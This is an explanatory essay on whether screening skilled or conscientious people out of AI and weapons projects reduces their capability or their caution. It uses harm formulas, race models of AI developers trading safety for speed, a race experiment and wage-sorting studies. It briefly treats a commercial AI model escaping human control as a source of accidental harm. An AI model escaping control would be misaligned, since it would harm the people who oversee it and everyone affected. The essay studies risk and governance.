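# Does screening out top talent make dangerous AI projects less capable or less careful?

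## How could losing skilled staff make a project safer, or more dangerous?

AI projects lose some of the people best able to build advanced systems when engineers refuse military contracts, researchers resign from companies whose plans alarm them, or secret laboratories turn away applicants they do not trust. Many of these projects go ahead with whoever remains. People who worry about AI disagree on whether that leaves the world better off. Some think a project short of talent builds weaker systems, which do less harm. Others think such a project does more harm because it makes more mistakes and has fewer people who would object to a bad plan.

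Both views came up in one online argument in February 2024. Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, urged people not to join even the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are trying to build AI with the full range of human abilities. When someone asked whether it would really be better for less competent people to take those jobs, Ellen answered that he would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join. He argued that safety work helps the companies sell more products and that idealistic staff lend them legitimacy. If idealistic people stopped joining, he said, their whole community might start trying to restrict the companies. A commenter replied that someone less qualified would take the job, and would on average be "both less skilled and less motivated toward safety".

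CNAS's *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018) is an early argument for the second view as it applies to military work. The essay is by Gregory Allen of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Google had just announced that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to classify images in drone footage, after roughly 4,000 of its 85,000 employees signed a petition. Allen called such refusals "a great moral hazard". He thought armies would adopt AI as surely as they had adopted electricity, and that they would need talented researchers to help them stay within ethical limits. His argument depends heavily on adoption being inevitable. If enough refusals could stop a project, or delay it for a decade, the quality of the advice inside it would matter much less. Allen's colleague Paul Scharre was milder when more than 2,400 AI researchers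 pledged not to build autonomous weapons. Knight (2018) reported that Scharre wanted researchers not just to opt out but also to explain their concerns to policymakers and soldiers.

Screening out is any process that keeps able people off a project. They may leave or refuse to join (self-selection), or the project may bar them or drive them out (exclusion). Capability is how powerful a system the project can build and how soon. Care is how well the project avoids accidents and unintended harm, which takes both will and skill. Accidental harm is damage that nobody running the project intended, while deliberate harm is damage the owners cause by using the finished system as they intend.

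The last two terms are close to, but not exactly the same as, a distinction that *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) draws between accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where people use AI unethically. For example, a fraudster who uses a company's chatbot to cheat pensioners is misusing AI, but the damage is accidental from the project's side because nobody running the company wanted it. An accident can still be the project's fault, as when a laboratory skips its tests and causes a disaster.

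### What leaves with the staff

In the same 2024 argument, the philosopher Derek Shiller asked Ellen whether he wanted the companies to hire "less capable or less worried people" for safety jobs. When someone leaves, a project can lose skill, concern about risk, or both, as well as a person willing to object.

Skill affects how careful a project is as well as how capable it is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes safety as an aspect of performance and acknowledges that some design choices improve safety and performance together. A team that cannot work out why its system fails will have trouble making it either stronger or safer. Losing a very good engineer may therefore both lower capability and raise the failure rate, even if that engineer never thought about ethics.

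But skilled staff make a project safer only if they apply their skill. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the self-driving Uber car that killed a person in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe allow that more or better engineers might have helped, but the pressure would have remained. The unit was unwilling to use a precaution it already had, and perhaps had nobody prepared to refuse to switch it off.

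Psych Safety's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* summarises a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman, which explains why a declining organisation may lose its critics when it most needs them. The people who care most about quality would make the most effective critics, but they are also likely to leave soonest. Keeping one critic as a token does not help much. In Lyndon Johnson's administration, colleagues made a doubter the official devil's advocate, listened to him periodically and discounted his views. Hirschman argued from examples, such as customers who switched from the Nigerian railways to lorries, and he was not writing about employees. The same process may occur in AI laboratories, but his book does not measure how strong it would be there.

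Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2007 essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* that when moderates leave a group, the middle of the group shifts towards the fanatics, and the next mildest member becomes the odd one out. He compared this to a trapped gas, which gets colder when its fastest atoms escape. A debunking of the cult study he used as an illustration has since been published, and even a sound study of a cult would be weak evidence about weapons engineers.

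Resigning can also draw public attention to an objection. When the researcher Jacob Coxon announced a resignation from Anthropic on September 9, 2026, over the fear that AI could cause human extinction, public attention to the risk surged within days, according to *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Others had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings, but this time key people still at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). By October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that elite researchers were leading a revolt inside their own companies. A resignation can have this effect only if the person leaving is free to talk.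 A weapons scientist who resigns from a classified programme usually has to keep the reasons private, so the project may lose a critic without the public ever hearing the objection.

It is unclear how long a careful person keeps the will to take precautions. The careers charity 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should take a job that makes AI more powerful, and published the 11 replies it received as *Anonymous advice*. One expert thought that having more concerned people on staff would help build the political will inside a company to deal with safety, but warned that some people join to learn, make friends among their colleagues, and end up agreeing that the risk is overblown without ever having heard a good argument for that view. Joe Carlsmith described the same danger in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* when he took a job at Anthropic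 in November 2025, and added that salary and shares can also distort a person's judgement. Competition also reduces caution. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged behind chose the unsafe option more often. If newcomers lose their caution within a year or two, failing to hire them makes less difference to a project's caution than it seems.

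### The arithmetic of harm

A simple formula shows what the two sides disagree about. Let C be capability and F the failure rate, meaning how often the system or the people building it go wrong in a harmful way. A more powerful system does more damage each time it fails, so

accidental harm = a × C × F

deliberate harm = d × C

where a and d are constants for a given project. Screening out lowers C, which reduces both kinds of harm. If it also raises F, it pushes accidental harm back up.

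The same loss of skilled staff can make one project safer and another more dangerous, depending on how much of each project's expected harm (harm weighted by its probability) comes from accidents. Suppose, for illustration, that screening cuts a project's capability by 20% and raises its failure rate by 50%. Deliberate harm then falls to 0.8 times its previous level, and accidental harm rises to 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times its previous level. If accidents made up 40 of 100 units of expected harm and deliberate use the other 60, both become 48, and the total drops to 96. If the shares are reversed, accidental harm rises from 60 to 72, deliberate harm falls from 40 to 32, and the total rises to 104.

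| Accidents' share of harm before screening | Accidental harm after | Deliberate harm after | Total after (100 before) | Rise in failure rate at which the total stays at 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 12 | 72 | 84 | 250% |
| 40% | 48 | 48 | 96 | 62.5% |
| 50% | 60 | 40 | 100 | 50% |
| 60% | 72 | 32 | 104 | about 42% |
| 100% | 120 | 0 | 120 | 25% |

The last column gives the rise in failure rate that would keep total harm level after a 20% loss of capability. For accidental harm alone, that rise is 25%, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. In general, if capability falls by a fraction c and accidents make up a share s of the harm, total harm stays level when the failure rate rises by c / (s × (1 − c)).

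Losing skilled staff makes a weapon less harmful if it rarely malfunctions and nearly all the damage it does is intended, unless its builders become far more careless. If a system's owners intend no harm, as with a commercial model that might escape human control, all the harm would come from accidents, so even a small increase in carelessness could make the project more dangerous.

The size of the capability loss matters just as much. If the project finds replacements who are nearly as good, c may be only 5%. With accidents at 40 of 100 units, a 13% rise in the failure rate would then cancel the benefit. The commenter who answered Ellen had this situation in mind and recommended even jobs that make AI more powerful, reasoning that someone else would do the work about as well but without the concern for safety.

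*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post that always advises against joining a leading AI company, questions two assumptions behind this argument: that the careful recruit adds no more capability than the replacement would, and that the recruit makes the company safer. The post grants that the first may hold, though it is uncomfortable to rest humanity's future on not being too good at one's job. It doubts the second, because commercial pressure turns most safety work into support for the next product. In terms of the formula, the post denies that the careful recruit lowers F by much. If that is right, a careful engineer who refuses the job makes the project only slightly less careful and may make it somewhat less capable.

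People also disagree about whether to count deliberate harm in the sum, and no value of F can settle that. A government may regard the damage its weapon does to an enemy as the purpose of the project and a way to prevent something worse, so it would see a weaker weapon as a loss. The people who refuse to build the weapon usually count that damage as harm.

### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, C and F vary independently, but they may be linked. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) presents a mathematical model in which each developer divides one resource, such as computing power, between performance and safety. In this model, achieving the same level of safety can take more of the resource as performance rises. With the resources for safety held fixed, a 1% rise in performance lowers safety by about θ%. If θ were 1, a project that lost 20% of its performance would get 25%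 more safety from the same resources, which would offset some of the care it lost when staff left. One of the experts who wrote to 80,000 Hours pointed out an effect in the other direction: better safety work may lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have thought too risky.

Delay is missing too. Losing staff may delay a system without making the eventual system any weaker, and whether the delay helps depends on how other people use the time. Another of the experts imagined that humanity survives for only five years after inventing human-level AI, and that some safety problem takes 20 years to solve without such an AI to study and 10 years with one. The five years after the invention would then be enough to solve half the problem, and the other half would take ten years of work beforehand. In that case, slowing a project down would help a good deal. But delay may also lead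 more developers to reach human-level AI at about the same time, which could make each of them less patient.

Harm also does not always shrink smoothly with capability. A nuclear device that falls just short of a chain reaction produces no nuclear explosion. When a weapon does not work at all below some threshold, a modest loss of skill may prevent all of the deliberate harm if the project is near the threshold, and none of it if the project is well above. Accidents can have thresholds too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms developing AI while a safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a steady speed. The risk of disaster depends on the distance D = A − X between the most advanced capability A and the threshold X, and a firm that stays exactly at the threshold runs no risk. If A is 10 and X is 9, again as an illustration, a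 20% cut in capability takes the firm below the threshold and ends the danger. If X is 5, the same cut only reduces the distance from 5 to 3. A formula that makes harm proportional to capability leaves out these thresholds, as well as rivals, who may overtake a weakened project or relax because of it.

Losing skilled staff can also change who gets hurt. Suppose a weapon strikes the wrong place in 10 of every 100 attacks, and less skilled staff raise this to 15. The weapon now hits its intended target 85 times instead of 90, a small drop in deliberate harm, but strikes on bystanders rise by half. Adding the two kinds of harm together hides this change, which would matter a great deal to most people and under the laws of war.

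AI can cause unintended harm even when it works as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of AI that tracks an enemy's nuclear forces so well that the enemy fears losing them and escalates first in a crisis. Better engineers would make that system work better and so increase the danger.

### Why good evidence is hard to find

To apply the formula, we need to know how much capability a project loses when people stay away and how much its failure rate changes. Nobody can run an experiment to measure these effects. There are few relevant projects, and the most dangerous ones are secret. Even commercial developers have incentives to withhold important information, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that there is little real-world exposure to catastrophic AI risks to learn from, and that the evidence comes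 mainly from capability tests and expert judgement.

Comparisons between programmes can also mislead. A programme that cannot attract good scientists often has less money, worse equipment and more frightened managers than one that can, and any of these could explain its accidents. A bad safety record may be the reason staff are missing rather than the result, because careful people avoid places they believe to be reckless. Outsiders also often learn of an accident only because somebody inside complained, so a laboratory that has lost everyone who would complain may have a public record that looks very safe.

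## Does it matter whether the leader or a follower loses the staff?

A project that loses skilled staff usually has rivals, and the loss changes their behavior too. If the project was ahead, its lead shrinks and it may start skipping tests to stay in front. If it was behind, the leader may feel able to slow down. Resignations could therefore raise the risk of an accident when the leader loses staff and lower it when a follower does.

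Most theoretical work on this starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). It presents a race model, a mathematical model in which rival developers trade safety against speed.

### The race model

Each team has a capability c, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes as how quickly the team could develop AI without precautions, given its "talent, money, and other resources". Losing skilled staff lowers c. Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

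A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model covers accidental harm but not deliberate harm.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the follower by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way would give the follower a payoff of about s − Δ, while staying behind gives it (1 − e)s. The follower stays behind as long as

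s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if its lead Δ is larger than e. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

For example, if e = 0.6, the leader's capability is 0.8 and the follower's is 0.5, then the lead is 0.3. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so the risk is 50%. If the leader chose 0.7 instead, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.4. The follower would overtake, because winning would give it a payoff of almost 0.4, while losing would give it (1 − 0.6) × 0.7 = 0.28.

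If the follower loses 0.1 of capability, the lead grows to 0.4 and the risk falls to 33%. If the leader loses 0.1, the lead shrinks to 0.2 and the risk rises to 67%. If the leader loses 0.4, the follower overtakes it and wins with a lead of 0.1, and the risk is 83%.

| Who loses capability | First team | Second team | Risk if all capabilities are public | Risk if each team knows only its own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
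| Nobody | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Follower loses 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 33% | 50% |
| Leader loses 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 67% | 56% |
| Leader loses 0.1 and the follower gains it | 0.7 | 0.6 | 83% | 56% |
| Leader loses 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 83% | 69% |
| Each loses 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 50% | 56% |
| Each loses 20% | 0.64 | 0.40 | 60% | 60% |

The fourth row shows what happens when people leave the leader to work for the follower. The lead then shrinks by twice the loss.

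The last column uses another result from the same paper. When each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), where n is the number of teams. With two teams and e = 0.6, that is c/1.6. A follower's loss then does nothing for safety, because the leader does not know about it and so does not take more care. In this model, a boycott of the follower helps only if the leader finds out, for example through a well-publicised walkout. A secret laboratory's quiet failure to recruit would not help.

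When there are more than two teams and their capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two matters. Suppose a third team has a capability of 0.45. If the second team drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the third team becomes the leader's nearest rival, and the risk falls to 42% instead of the 33% it would reach without the third team. If the third team loses staff instead, the risk does not change.

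The effect of a given loss depends on enmity, e. Each 0.1 of lead changes the risk by 0.1/e, which is 17 percentage points at e = 0.6 and 10 points at e = 1. A leader whose lead is well above e can lose some staff without cutting safety. A measured gap between real laboratories can't be put straight into the formula, because the lead has to be in the same units as the time that safety work takes.

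### Staff who refuse to cut corners

In the race model, teams choose their level of safety purely by calculation. Real staff sometimes refuse to go below a certain safety standard, and it matters a great deal which team they work for.

In the earlier example with a 50% risk, if the follower's engineers will not accept a safety below 0.4, the follower's score can be at most 0.1. The leader can then win with a safety of 0.7, and the risk falls to 30%. If those engineers leave and their replacements have no such standard, the risk returns to 50%. The follower never builds the AI in either case, so its engineers reduce the risk only by making their team easier to beat.

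If only the leader's engineers have a safety standard, and it is 0.7, the follower overtakes with a safety of just under 0.4 and the risk rises to 60%. A stricter standard would lower that risk, because the follower could win without cutting safety as much. If the leader insists on complete safety, the follower wins with a safety of about 0.7. Having a standard at the leader reduces the overall risk only if the standard is above 0.8. All this assumes that the leader would rather lose than compromise.

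In later models, a team that restrains itself can lead its rivals to slow down too. Firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should also slow down, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for a race between three identical laboratories. When one of them cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two reduce the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. The same restraint by all three would lower it to 6%. In this model, a careful laboratory has some influence on its rivals, but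 much less than a rule that binds everyone.

### When skilled staff make safety cheaper

Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety work slows every team by the same amount. This is probably the model's least realistic assumption for this question, because a good engineer may find a fault in a day that a weaker one would take a month to find.

A small change fixes this. Let a team's score be c − ks, where k is the speed it gives up for complete safety. Skilled staff lower k. Write k₁ for the leader's cost and k₂ for the follower's. To match the leader's score, the follower can afford a safety of (k₁s − Δ)/k₂. Setting this equal to (1 − e)s, its payoff from staying behind, gives

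s = Δ / (k₁ − (1 − e)k₂).

When both teams have the same k, this becomes Δ/(ke), which equals the original Δ/e when k = 1. Safety therefore increases when it is less burdensome for both teams. If k rises from 1 to 1.25 for both teams, the risk in the example rises from 50% to 60%.

If only one team loses its skill at safety, the difference between leader and follower gets wider:

| Who loses staff | Risk if only capability falls by 0.1 | Risk if only k rises to 1.25 | Risk if both happen |
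| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader | 67% | 65% | 76% |
| Follower | 33% | 40% | 20% |

The follower becoming worse at safety can make the world safer, because winning would then be more dangerous for the follower itself, so it is less tempted to try. But this works only if the follower knows how bad its safety has become, and a team that has lost its safety experts has also lost the people most likely to tell it. If it still believes that k₂ is 1, it is as tempted to overtake as before, and the loss of safety skill doesn't make the world safer.

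A more serious problem with the result for the follower is that only the winner can cause a disaster in the race model. A laboratory in second place can also lose control of a system or let someone steal it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* covers both possibilities. It compares giving cheaper computing power to the developer that is better at turning it into performance with giving it to the weaker one. The outcome depends on θ, the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1%.

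If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the stronger developer is safer than helping the weaker one whenever θ is above −1, which covers every case in which performance makes safety harder and some in which it makes safety easier. This fits the race model, where a wider lead is better. If each developer can cause a disaster, helping the stronger one is still safer when θ is high enough, but it is worse when θ is low, because the weaker one cuts corners to keep up. The paper deals with computing power, not people, but taking skilled people away from a follower would widen the gap in much the same way and could have the same bad effect. The paper's results are patterns found by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, and they have not been proven to hold in general.

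More productive safety research may also tempt developers to go faster. Gan varies how much knowledge a month of safety research produces. When it produces 25% more, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept their research share at 50% of their computing power. They raise it to 61% instead, and the probability falls only to 66%. Better safety staff still help a good deal, but the race cancels about a quarter of the benefit. When safety research produces 25% less, the research share rises to its limit of 95% and the probability of catastrophe rises to 89%. The three laboratories are identical, so the calculation applies to a loss of safety skill across the whole industry and can't show whether the loss matters more at a leader or a follower.

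### Shortages that affect everyone

Screening out may also affect a whole field, for example when a generation of graduates decides not to build advanced AI at all. The models give conflicting answers about whether this would help.

In the race model, equal losses leave the lead and the risk unchanged if capabilities are public, and equal percentage losses increase the risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* finds that raising the price of computing power for two identical developers improves safety only if θ, which measures how much harder systems become to make safe as they grow more powerful, is greater than α/β. Here α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to extra computing power. If safety and performance respond equally, θ has to be above 1. A general shortage therefore helps when powerful systems are so much harder to make safe that resources alone cannot keep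 up.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings human-level AI sooner, but that the effect on the risk once it arrives reverses at a critical number of firms. According to the University of Chicago account, extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors. If skilled staff count as a resource, a general shortage would delay human-level AI however many firms are competing, but it would make a race between a few firms more dangerous and a race between many firms less dangerous.

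### Danger that comes from capability itself

In the race model, the winner's capability doesn't directly affect the danger. A leader at 8.0 with a follower at 7.7 runs the same risk as a leader at 0.8 with a follower at 0.5. Many people who worry about advanced AI would reject this, since they fear powerful systems more than weak ones even when the developers are equally careful.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Two firms advance a technology, and the risk of disaster depends only on how far the more advanced firm has gone, so the rival's position has no direct effect. In this setting, a loss of staff helps directly only when it happens to the leader.

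*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, also ties the danger to the most advanced capability. Suppose people can handle a level of 9, the leader is at 10 and a follower is at 7. The danger ends if the leader loses 20% of its capability, while the same loss by the follower changes nothing. But weakening the leader lowers the most advanced capability only to the next rival's level, so if the follower is at 9.5, the danger remains even after the leader's loss.

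Staff losses also affect the firms' choices in these models. In *Racing to Ruin*, weakening the follower's technology reduces the leader's incentive to push ahead, or at least doesn't increase it, so the follower's loss may help too. The follower's loss could have the opposite effect in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In one of its equilibria, the leader may pause until the follower catches up, and then both advance at a safe pace. The follower races to catch up, partly because the leader would be less willing to wait if it went slowly. A follower slowed by losing its engineers might discourage the leader from waiting in the same way.

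The answer depends on what makes AI dangerous. If the main danger is close rivals rushing, it is worse for the leader to lose staff than for a follower to. But if the main danger is the power of the most advanced system, the leader losing staff may be better, provided the follower is far behind. Both dangers are probably real, and the models do not show which is larger.

*Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) suggests that it may also matter who the most reckless competitor is. In its model, all the players end up equally reckless, and the most reckless one alone determines which levels of recklessness can last. If that holds for AI, driving the cautious people out of any serious competitor, leader or follower, could make every competitor less careful.

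### An experiment with a simple race

All of these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people actually behave in a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In every round, each participant chose Safe development, which advanced the company by 1 step, or Unsafe development, which advanced it by 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, far more than anyone could expect to earn from the rounds.

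A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe moves, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. The 10% group, added later, chose it 64% of the time. The researchers also expected people's general willingness to gamble to predict their Unsafe moves, but it did not.

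The results about competition come from exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after seeing that the predictions had failed. In their main regressions, the opponent's last move was the most robust predictor of a participant's next move. In the most detailed version, for a participant who had just played Safe and had an average position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. But in the type of analysis the researchers had planned, the participant's own last move was the stronger predictor.

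The evidence about leading and following is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). This is the direction the race model predicts, but the result was statistically significant only when the analysis also controlled for each participant's first move. Without that control, the coefficient was −0.238 (p = 0.113). When the participant had just played Unsafe and the opponent had played Safe, the estimate changed sign, and being further ahead went with more Unsafe play.

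These results are weak evidence about how laboratories would behave. The participants were strangers playing for a bonus of at most £5, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. The two players in each pair also had the same abilities, so a participant could fall behind only by choosing Safe more often than the opponent. The experiment did not test how people behave when they fall behind for another reason, as a laboratory might after losing its best engineers.

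## Do the most skilled people refuse, or the most conscientious?

In the race models, a departure reduces a project's capability, which is true only if the people who leave are good at the work. But people who refuse dangerous work on moral grounds may be no more skilled than those who accept it. In that case the project mostly loses people who mind doing harm, and its capability falls less than you would expect from the number of refusals. If the people who refuse are also the best engineers, the project loses capability as well as people who mind doing harm.

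Conscience here means how much a person minds causing harm, which is different from diligence. An engineer who does not care whom a missile kills may still check every weld, and a laboratory full of such engineers might have few accidents but nobody who objects to its purpose.

### What links skill to conscience

Suppose the most conscientious 30% of the people qualified for a project refuse to join it. If ability and conscience both follow a bell curve and are uncorrelated, the remaining 70% are as able on average as the original group. With a weak correlation of 0.2, they are about 0.1 standard deviations less able, or 1.5 points on an IQ scale. With a correlation of −0.2, they are more able by the same amount. Their average conscience falls by 0.5 standard deviations whatever the correlation. So moral refusals change the average conscience of a project's staff much more than their average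 skill, unless the two traits are strongly correlated.

Skilled people may also leave for reasons unrelated to morality. If a laboratory pays every engineer 100, one who can earn 120 elsewhere will leave and one who can earn 95 will stay, even if neither objects to the work. Secrecy can have a similar effect, because researchers with important results to publish lose more from it. So if the best people leave a weapons laboratory, that doesn't show they objected to weapons.

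### Who accepts harmful work

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, provide the most direct evidence on conscience. They start from a simple model in which a person accepts a job if

w − c − θI ≥ u

where w is the wage, c is the effort the job takes, I is how immoral people generally think the job is, θ is how much this person minds doing immoral things, and u is the value of the person's best alternative. When I rises, people with a high θ drop out, and employers have to pay more to attract the same number of workers. The model therefore predicts an immorality wage premium, meaning extra pay for work widely seen as immoral compared with similar work. It also predicts that the people who mind least will do the work. Adam Smith reasoned in much the same way in 1776 about opera singers and dancers, whose high pay he put down partly to the public's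 low opinion of their professions.

Schneider and colleagues looked for the premium in real wages by comparing hourly pay in Swiss industries from 2010 to 2016 with people's ratings of how moral or immoral those industries were. They first chose 20 industries themselves, including weapons, tobacco and gambling, and had 177 students rate them. Industries one standard deviation higher in perceived immorality paid 14.8% more. The researchers worried that they might have unconsciously picked industries that suited their theory, so they had assistants who did not know the research question choose 50 others. The premium was then 7.4% using students' ratings and 9.1% using ratings from 303 people broadly representative of German- and French-speaking Switzerland.

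These figures adjust for workers' age, sex, nationality, experience and managerial duties, among other things, but they do not rule out differences in ability. If banks and weapons makers need more able people than other employers do, they would pay more even if nobody objected to the work.

To remove such differences, Schneider and colleagues created a laboratory labour market with 240 participants in 2017. They first tested participants' honesty with a die-rolling game. Participants earned more by reporting a higher number than they had rolled, but if another player believed the lie, that player and a UNICEF fund for malaria treatment both lost money. They classified the 66 people who lied for gain as "immoral" types and the other 174 as "moral".

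Participants then competed in groups of six, over 15 rounds, for jobs advising a stranger who had to choose one of ten options. Nine earned the stranger money and paid for a child's malaria treatment, while the tenth earned the stranger nothing and took a treatment away. In some groups the job was to recommend a good option, and in the others it was to recommend the harmful one and write that it would save the most children. After each round, everyone in the group saw how much the people who had worked had earned, along with their photographs.

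Moral types offered to do the harmful work 61.6% of the time, compared with 90.6% for immoral types, and their employment rate was 26.6 percentage points lower. When the job was to give good advice, almost everyone offered to work and the two types asked for similar pay, so the difference in the harmful market came from the nature of the job. Even so, moral types did harmful work in about half of the rounds.

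### Refusing when someone else will do the job

Refusing could do some good in that experiment, because it might leave a job undone. In a second study in 2023, with 354 participants, Schneider and colleagues made sure that every job would be filled. Every group had exactly four jobs to fill in each round, and if the participants refused or asked for too much money, computer workers took the jobs.

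In the harmful job, workers chose a false statement about gun deaths among American children, which the researchers would show to people in the United States. They also moved money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which opposes gun regulation. Workers could move CHF 0.60 (about $0.60), or give up CHF 0.20 of their own earnings to move only CHF 0.40. The computer workers always moved the larger amount, so a participant who cared only about the result should have taken the job and moved the smaller amount.

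Moral types still offered to work less often than immoral types (79.4% of the time, against 96.8%), and they asked for more money when they did offer. One participant gave up substantial earnings by leaving the experiment, knowing that this would not change the donations.

| | First study | Second study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of participants who were moral types | 72.5% | 46.3% |
| Moral types' offers to do harmful work | 61.6% | 79.4% |
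| Immoral types' offers to do harmful work | 90.6% | 96.8% |
| Gap in employment in harmful work | 26.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Extra pay per round compared with neutral work | CHF 2.58 | CHF 0.53 |
| Could a refusal leave a job undone? | Yes | No |

Schneider and colleagues conclude that people dislike doing immoral work personally, apart from any wish to reduce the harm it causes. So a dangerous project can't count on keeping its most conscientious staff by arguing that careful people should take the job because someone worse otherwise would. In the second study that argument was plainly true, and many moral types still refused.

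### How people behaved once they had the job

The simplest version of the claim that screening makes a project sloppier is that people who mind harm stay away, and the people who remain do less to prevent it. Schneider and colleagues could test both parts in their second study, because workers in the harmful job could pay CHF 0.20 to reduce the damage. A third set of groups had a good job, which moved money to the gun-safety charity, and those workers could pay the same amount to move more of it.

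About 34% of workers made the costly choice in harmful work, compared with 17% in good work, a gap of 17.2 percentage points. The researchers had expected the share to be lower in harmful work.

Individual workers mostly fitted the theory. Across both kinds of work, moral types made the costly choice in 40% of cases and immoral types in 16%. But the refusals changed the mix of workers very little. The study's employment figures imply that moral types did about 39% of the harmful jobs and 45% of the good ones. Given how often each type made the costly choice, that difference would have made such choices only one or two percentage points rarer in harmful work. Something about the job itself had a much larger effect, making them more common in harmful work.

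Schneider and colleagues suggest three explanations, all of which they thought of after seeing the result. Harmful work paid more, so its workers could more easily afford the CHF 0.20. When the researchers allowed for wages, the gap fell to 9.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. People who took the harmful job may have used the smaller transfer as a cheap way to feel better about it (moral cleansing). Or those with the good job may have felt they had already done enough and could be selfish (moral licensing). The experiment could not test cleansing or licensing.

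Other evidence suggests that a good employer can make people behave better. Burbano and Chiles (2018) found that American workers were less likely to say they would lie to an employer they thought was socially responsible, apparently because they would have felt worse about it. If a bad reputation has the opposite effect, staff at a laboratory with one might be more willing to hide a failed test from their managers. But the study measured what people said they would do, and it compared responsible employers with ordinary ones, not harmful ones.

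The second study therefore counts against the idea that a workforce with fewer moral people must do less to limit harm. It does not show that a weapons laboratory would be careful, because participants knew exactly how much harm they could prevent and what it would cost them, and no manager pressed them to choose the larger transfer. The engineers who switched off the emergency brake in Uber's self-driving car faced both uncertainty and pressure.

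The harm in the experiment was also deliberate rather than accidental, since the purpose of the job was to move money to the National Rifle Association. The work required no real skill. Participants filled in a letter on a form in the first study and swapped LEGO bricks in the second, so exceptional ability gave no advantage. The experiments show who was willing to work, but not whether the refusers would have been better at a difficult job.

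### Are the people who care about an employer's ethics more able?

In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026) had an unusually good measure of ability. They used records of the Swedish private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017 and concentrated on men, because the army had tested their reasoning when they enlisted. A psychologist had also interviewed each man and scored traits such as persistence and willingness to take responsibility. The researchers asked 300 people online to rate the environmental sustainability of 95 industries, then compared the top fifth with the rest.

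Men in the sustainable industries averaged 5.7 on the reasoning test, which is scored from 1 to 9, while men elsewhere averaged 5.0. On the psychologist's score they averaged 5.3 against 5.0, and 38% had a university degree, compared with 12%. Yet they earned about 8% less than otherwise similar men in the same occupations. Krueger and colleagues put the pay gap at 5% to 10%, depending on which workers they compare, and think the most likely explanation is that people accept less pay to work for a greener employer.

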